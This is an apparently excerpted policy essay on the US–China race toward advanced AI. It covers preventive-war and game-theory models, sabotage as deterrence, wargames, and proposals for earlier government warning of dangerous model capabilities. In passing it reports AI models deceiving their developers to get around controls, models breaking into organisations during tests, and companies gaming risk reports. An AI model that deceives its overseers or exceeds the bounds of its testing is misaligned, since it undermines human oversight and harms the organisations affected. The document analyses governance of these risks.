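*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that may develop nuclear weapons and another that watches it imperfectly. If they don't reach a deal, the watcher waits until the weapon seems imminent before attacking, because war is expensive and the programme may stall by itself. Bas and Coe find that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain how most real confrontations of this kind turned out. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result, the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does.

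A government that misjudges a rival's progress can attack too late or too early. Suppose it plans to attack when the rival is three months from finishing a weapon, but its information is four months old. By the time it attacks, the rival has had the weapon for a month. If it instead overestimates the rival's progress by nine months, it will start a war when the rival still needs a year.

Better intelligence would prevent both mistakes, but Bas and Coe find that better monitoring may encourage states to start nuclear programmes. One possible reason is that a state that trusts its intelligence about a rival can safely wait before acting, which makes the early stages of a programme less dangerous for the rival. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds that a measure that discourages one country may encourage another, so governments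 have to judge each measure country by country.

The theory is harder to apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A bomb needs a certain amount of uranium or plutonium, and a test shows that it works, but nobody knows which training run would produce an AI that changes the balance of power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that tests of AI's abilities are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war.

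In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps suggests that faster AI development could make the world more stable. She thinks much of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate, and faster development would shorten that period. But it would also leave less time for safety work, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states take the greatest risks when the way forward is clear. Faster development may therefore reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of accidents.

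### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their idea "mutually assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Under this doctrine, if one state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, 2025). The sabotage could range from hidden cyberattacks on a training run to bombing data centres. A state that expected sabotage would have little reason to make the bid.

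The threat works only if rivals can detect such a bid in time and the state making the bid knows they can. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about the other side's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. It also questions whether the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

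The argument about targets is the weaker part of this criticism. A saboteur doesn't have to destroy a whole industry to delay it, and AI models that can take over a hardened test network make a damaging cyberattack more plausible than it was in 2025. But the threat of a few months' delay deters much less than the threat of a nuclear strike, and the victim might not realise it had been attacked.

The lack of a clear point at which to attack is a more serious problem. Anthropic finished training the model behind Mythos 5.2 well before the public saw it. A rival that waited for the release would have been too late to stop the training, and one that wanted to act earlier would have had to rely on spying or on a guess it was very confident in. If governments agreed on a threshold and let each other check whether it had been crossed, the threat of attack would be more believable, but they would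 also be telling each other when to attack.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives another reason for doubt. Its basic model is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would do better if they cooperated. The United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other, and the sabotage doesn't keep the peace. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the model increases the instability. The result for repeated rounds is unusual, because players who expect to meet again generally find it easier to cooperate.

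A government could also prepare to live with a rival's success. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. This strategy depends less on accurate intelligence than sabotage does, since a well-defended power grid is useful whether the rival is two months ahead or two years behind. But it does nothing about an accident in the rival's laboratory that harms everyone.

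### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give the winner overwhelming military power, a rival has a strong motive to attack before it is finished. A developer who rushes is more likely to lose control of it. Even if the project succeeds, the people who run it may become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

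They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the first country to build AGI gains 10 and the second gains 4. If both race, or both hold back, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, it has an 80% chance. Any AI that a racing country builds also carries an extra danger, which lowers both countries' payoffs by the same amount. One country's expected payoffs are as follows:

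| Cost of the extra danger | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 4.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2 |

When the penalty for danger is 1, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 6 instead of the 7 it would get if both held back. Knowing what the rival is doing doesn't help in this prisoner's dilemma. When the penalty is 5, a country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. In this trust dilemma, both would hold back if each could be sure the other would, so reliable information could stop the race.

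*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges this conclusion. A company that might lose a fortune on a risky investment normally waits until it knows more. In the race the paper describes, fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting, and players go ahead however large the catastrophe might be. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise argues that Washington and Beijing each know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first.

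The example above shows why a shared catastrophe may fail to deter racing. If the rival is racing, it will probably build the dangerous AI anyway, so a country that holds back suffers most of the harm and loses the prize as well. But a large enough catastrophe does stop the race in this example. Once the harm from the extra danger exceeds 9, a country should hold back even if its rival races, because a careful country still has a 20% chance of building the AI first. The size of the catastrophe would be irrelevant only if the rival were certain to cause it anyway.

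Supporters of restraint reply that the rival's behaviour isn't fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a government that starts a race to protect itself may create the danger it feared. Rendall and colleagues say that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States may still be able to avoid such a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) calls mutual restraint the rational choice for both the United States and China.

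The disagreement is largely about how dangerous a hurried AGI would be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result with a RAND model in which two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. Countries tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

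The model assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks, but real governments may not. If Trump rates the danger at 1 and Xi rates it at 5, Trump will race whatever Xi does, and Xi will race because Trump does. Accurate intelligence about each other's AI models wouldn't change either decision. Evidence that persuaded both leaders of the danger might, so sharing safety tests could be more useful here than sharing capability scores.

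### What happens when people play the race

Nobody has watched a real race to superintelligence, and nuclear strategists have a similar problem. According to a War on the Rocks article on wargames, researchers have no nuclear wars between countries to study, so they use games to see how people decide under pressure with incomplete information.

Academics have run Intelligence Rising, a game about developing advanced AI, since 2019. Players usually form four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and a leading AI company from each country. They use cards and dice, so a team can choose what to work on but can't be sure of success. The organisers reported that in 43 games over four years, players repeatedly negotiated international agreements and then had trouble making them hold. Cyber security often mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the direction of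 a game. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), government teams falling behind sometimes resorted to military action.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The American team's decision is some evidence of how informed people behave when they think they are in a race, but the increased risk of invasion came from the moderator, so it isn't evidence about China.

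RAND's game Breakwater is closer to Bas and Coe's theory. Its designers want to know when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how players' beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. But RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes only early plays and calls the results "initial observations and hypotheses". These results can suggest what to study next, but they can't show how likely an attack is. Another RAND game, Tsunami, follows relations between states as they develop and deploy AGI (*Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, 2025).

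RAND has more experience with its Day After AGI exercises, in which players advise a simulated national security adviser during a crisis. Girven, writing for RAND, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one scenario in which players' responses depended heavily on how much time they thought they had. This fits Bas and Coe's finding about estimated time to completion, but the players were Americans advising an American official, so their responses can't show what Chinese leaders would do with the same estimate.

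Players in all these games risk nothing by being bold, even if they start a war over Taiwan. The organisers also tend to be worried about AI races already, and they may write rules that reward racing more than the real world does. On the other hand, real officials face pressure from voters, generals and companies that a two-hour game leaves out, and some of that pressure pushes them towards racing.

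Controlled experiments can test a single factor more cleanly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led human participants in a simplified race to develop AI less safely. That supports the worry that those who are behind will gamble, but the participants were not running a country. Few of these exercises directly test whether knowledge of a rival makes people more careful. Researchers could do so by running the same scenario many times, giving half the groups accurate intelligence about their rival and the rest only rumours, and comparing how often each half cut safety measures or attacked.

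## What would help governments learn sooner, and at what cost?

A government that wants earlier warning first has to decide which part of the delay to shorten. Testers inside an AI company can spot a new ability early, but they can't make a minister act on it. The main American proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Delay it would shorten | Legal power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing by CAISI | From the developer finding an ability to government specialists understanding it | None, while companies agree |
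| Compulsory reporting | From the developer finding an ability to an agency hearing of it | A new law |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | From the model gaining an ability to an outsider knowing | None if companies invite them, otherwise a new law |
| A centre that pools information | From one agency knowing to senior officials and other agencies understanding | Mostly existing presidential powers, plus money from Congress |
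| Responses agreed in advance | From officials knowing to the government acting | Mostly existing presidential powers |

### Voluntary testing

CAISI's existing agreements with five developers may miss the most important models. *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino's playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the agreements seem to cover only models a company intends to release, and recommends that CAISI negotiate access to internal models too.

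A company can refuse voluntary review, and one with something to hide has the most reason to. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that voluntary review is still the right place to start, because CAISI has most of the government's AI expertise and the best chance of keeping the companies cooperative. That is a good argument for starting there, but it doesn't help if a developer won't cooperate.

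Compulsory tests would also achieve little without more testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. Rosen and Covino want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget. They also want Congress to establish CAISI in law, because a president can undo what a predecessor set up. Bailey observes that the Trump administration had to rebuild much of the testing work that began under Biden's order.

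### What companies have to report now

The California Legislature passed SB 53, an AI safety law, in 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it imposes the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The larger developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

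Most incidents the law defines involve harm that has already happened. They include stolen weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A company that discovers its model can design a dangerous virus therefore has no incident to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms that companies don't have to tell the office about a specific and substantial danger.

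The quarterly summaries might mention such a danger, but a company can finish training a model and release it in less than three months, so a summary could arrive after the model is on sale. The clause that lets California pass incident reports to the federal government also doesn't mention the summaries, so the NSA might never see them.

The European Union comes closer to requiring reports about capabilities. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter that requires companies that sign the code to report a model's systemic risks to the Commission's AI Office before they put the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Each developer decides how much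 risk is acceptable, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must set their criteria in advance, so they can't relax them just before a release.

The Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. The AI Act is binding, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some went to developers of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If an answer is unsatisfactory, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, though it has few people to do so.

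The Medicare breach gives an idea of how much time such deadlines save. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September. If Australia had a 15-day rule like California's that covered the breach, the report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks sooner, and a five-day rule would have saved 24 days. Neither rule would have shortened the period of up to 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

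Congress could go further and require developers to report dangerous capabilities, including those of internal models. Companies might then avoid looking for anything they would have to report. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes pairing the duty to disclose with duties to test for catastrophic risks and bring in outside evaluators.

A company could still test half-heartedly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop a determined company from gaming it. He also complains that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for SB 53 and another "for real". Independent audits would make such evasion harder if the auditors could see the underlying tests.

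### Evaluators inside AI companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would put independent evaluators inside frontier labs with much the same access as employees. An evaluator who can read internal test results might learn of a new ability on the same day as the company's researchers. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, and Mowshowitz says OpenAI has made the same commitment.

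The access has been narrower than promised. Mowshowitz attributes this to companies protecting trade secrets, even when they mean well. Few evaluators also have the trust of both the companies and the public. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to METR's "monopoly on trust" and expresses doubt that these arrangements will last without legislation.

An evaluator shortens a government's awareness lag only if it can tell the government what it finds. A private evaluator that depends on a company's permission is in a weak position to object if the company wants evidence left out of a report, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

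Governments could learn sooner by placing examiners in AI companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends resident examiners like those who oversee large banks and nuclear plants, and notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in weapons factories. Bank supervisors routinely handle commercial secrets, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to keep examiners out. Recruiting enough examiners is a harder problem, because anyone who can judge a frontier model can probably earn far more by building one.

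### Pooling information and planning the response

Intelligence agencies may know which hostile groups want a biological weapon and where they are stuck, while AI companies know what their models can do. A company might not realise that its model can solve the problem holding up a foreign weapons programme, because the agency that knows about the problem can't tell the company.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) therefore proposes an AI threat fusion centre, where government and industry would share such information. She describes the events of June as a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went. The clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June already handles software flaws and includes some developers of open-source models, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. But Hersman argues that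 arrangements for dealing with hacking won't suit biology, where real cases are rare, the intelligence is more sensitive and no established channel exists.

A centre depends on trust, which she admits is low after June. Using classified information would also exclude many of the foreign researchers who understand the models best. But she argues that the next crisis will be a worse time to build relationships. A small group of cleared staff at each company would be enough to begin with.

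Rosen and Covino would give the job to an existing body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American intelligence agencies. CAISI would handle what companies and outside evaluators report. Using existing bodies would be quicker than founding a new centre, and companies may talk more freely to CAISI than to intelligence agencies.

Their most distinctive proposal is for officials to choose measurable signs that a model is nearing a dangerous threshold and tie each one to a response, such as stronger export controls or more money for automated defences. For example, the government might decide that if any model takes over a certain test network, CISA gets access to it within a week. A plan like this would have settled in advance whether CISA should get Mythos.

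A badly chosen sign could trigger the wrong response, or appear too late if scores jump as suddenly as they did on UK AISI's hardest network. Officials could reduce both risks by using several tests of different difficulty and starting with mild, easily reversed responses.

### Do crackdowns teach companies to keep quiet?

In July 2026 Leicht and Phillips-Robins, both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, warned of "governance by streetlight", in which officials regulate only the risks they happen to see. Suppose a developer finds that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. No law requires it to tell the federal government, and it has just watched officials shut down a rival's models over a flaw the rival considered minor. Its executives might therefore decide to say nothing, and officials would lose months they could have spent preparing for the danger.

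The June directive doesn't quite fit this account, because Amazon, not Anthropic, reported the flaw in Fable 5. A company might conclude that it should be careful about which outsiders test its models, but that would leave the government knowing less. Bailey writes that even before the crackdown, Anthropic could hardly give officials a clear picture of its work once the Pentagon had labelled it a security risk.

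A single crackdown does not necessarily stop the industry from coming forward. The best available test is the cryptographic disclosures that became public in December. The companies began private talks with the government in the summer, after or around the time of the crackdown, although they had every reason to expect an unwelcome response. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

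A weaker version of the argument still holds. AI companies depend on the same encryption as everyone else, so they gained from an organised repair. A company whose model can design a virus has much less to gain from disclosing it, and no victim's server logs would reveal that the company had kept quiet. The companies also spoke up before they knew that the government would ask them to stop the research, so what they do next time will be more informative.

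Nobody can count the discoveries that companies decided not to disclose. If three companies reported a discovery and two hid one, the public record would look the same as if only three companies had discovered anything.

A reporting law would weaken the incentive to hide capabilities, since failing to report them would be an offence. It would work better if companies knew roughly how the government would respond to a report. For instance, the government could promise to share its evidence and hear the developer's reply before restricting a model, except in an emergency.

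### Rules that outsiders can't check

The US government's testing framework may give officials earlier warning, but few others know what is in it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains why the non-profit group sued four agencies on 1 September. The group wanted to see the framework and learn which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on.

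The first release was 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn little from it except that two senior science officials had taken part in the discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September but that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

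On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, which lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office cited Freedom of Information Act exemptions for classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged material such as internal advice.

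The White House argues that tests related to national security may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because if they saw them, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry American officials. The argument is much weaker for hiding the legal basis for the scheme or the rules for choosing "trusted partners", who get a model before their competitors do.

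In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests copying older export controls. For decades the government published the key lengths or processor speeds that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the hacking abilities that trigger a review.

Developers might aim just below a public threshold, as Nvidia did when it designed chips for China to fit American export limits, but officials can revise the threshold when that happens. If the threshold is secret, outside experts can't point out that it is in the wrong place, and nobody can tell whether the government applies it equally to companies it dislikes.

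### Power, incumbents and leaks

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limits on access give a few companies and American agencies too much control over AI. It also argues that officials can use these limits to punish a company that defies them, and that limiting access distracts from repairing weak systems. The Stimson Center accepts that holding Mythos back for a while may have been right, but it doesn't want this to become the normal way to release a model.

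This is mainly a criticism of restrictions, and a government can learn about a model without restricting it. But early knowledge also gives a government power. If the NSA hears about a software flaw months before the public, the agency can help fix the flaw or use it to spy. Rules about who else must be told, and how soon, would limit the temptation to spy. It would also help to give the reports to a civilian agency as well as the NSA, and to require briefings for members of Congress from both parties.

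Established companies can also benefit from complicated rules because they can afford lawyers and evaluators and have the contacts to influence what Congress writes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden a good deal of state law. Amodei's November essay takes a better position, that states should be free to go further in most areas. SB 53 reduces the burden on small companies by exempting them from most duties. That is sensible while only a handful of companies can build frontier models, though a small company's model could still be dangerous.

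Whatever a company discloses can leak. A single office holding reports on every lab's most dangerous discoveries would be an attractive target for foreign spies, and a leaked method might be as useful to them as a stolen model. California limits who can read the reports on internal models and exempts them from public records requests. The drawback of such secrecy is that even state legislators may receive incident reports with parts removed (CalMatters, 2025).

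Agencies could collect less detail about each attack. Most officials need to know which systems are at risk and how urgently to fix them, not how the attack works. Someone has to check the details, but a few specialists can do that without copying them into a shared database.

### Is early warning better than resilience?

Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks' head start with Mythos may have been all defenders needed, because companies like Mozilla could repair their software quickly. That is true of Mozilla, but it is too optimistic about the many open-source maintainers who couldn't keep up with Anthropic's reports.

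| Threat | Are a few weeks' notice enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser or cloud service | Often | The company can update its software for most users quickly |
| Flaws in old industrial or volunteer-run software | Usually not | Repairs need scarce people or new equipment |
| Weaknesses in encryption | No | Replacement takes years, and spies may already have copied messages |
| Help with biological weapons | No | Vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring take a long time to prepare |
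| A dangerous open-weight model | Only before publication | Nobody can recall the copies |
| A shortage of AI chips for defence | No | The export decisions that caused it came months or years earlier |

Short notice still has some value in the harder cases. A developer that learns its model can help with biological weapons can strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. But users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the developer's only reliable choice is whether to publish it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to prepare tests for open-weight models now, because officials who can't tell safe ones from dangerous ones may ban them all.

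Resilience means making attacks less damaging, whoever carries them out and whether or not anyone saw them coming. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from a cyberattack no matter which country's model was used. Governments can protect against disease by stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens and requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

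The choice between a warning system and resilience depends on how honest companies are, as an invented example shows. Suppose a warning system alerts officials to 60% of dangerous capabilities in time, and they can then prevent 80% of the harm from those capabilities. That prevents 48% of the harm overall. Spending the same money on resilience prevents 40% of the harm from every capability, reported or not, so the warning system is slightly better. But if a crackdown makes companies more secretive and officials learn of only 40% of capabilities in time, the warning system prevents just 32% of the harm, and resilience is the better use of the money.

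Governments can invest in both early knowledge and resilience, and each makes the other more useful. Resilience is expensive, and a government that learns early that a model is good at attacking water systems knows where to spend first. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also consider perfect protection against pathogens nearly impossible, which strengthens the case for learning about dangerous biological models early and restricting them.

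American warning systems also have little influence over foreign developers. No matter how good its arrangements with American labs are, the US government could not stop a Chinese company from publishing an open model as capable as Mythos.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI may briefly help defenders more than attackers, and asks governments to pay for better defences. In August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter with a similar message. The Korea Times notes that the letter included no figure for how much anyone should spend.
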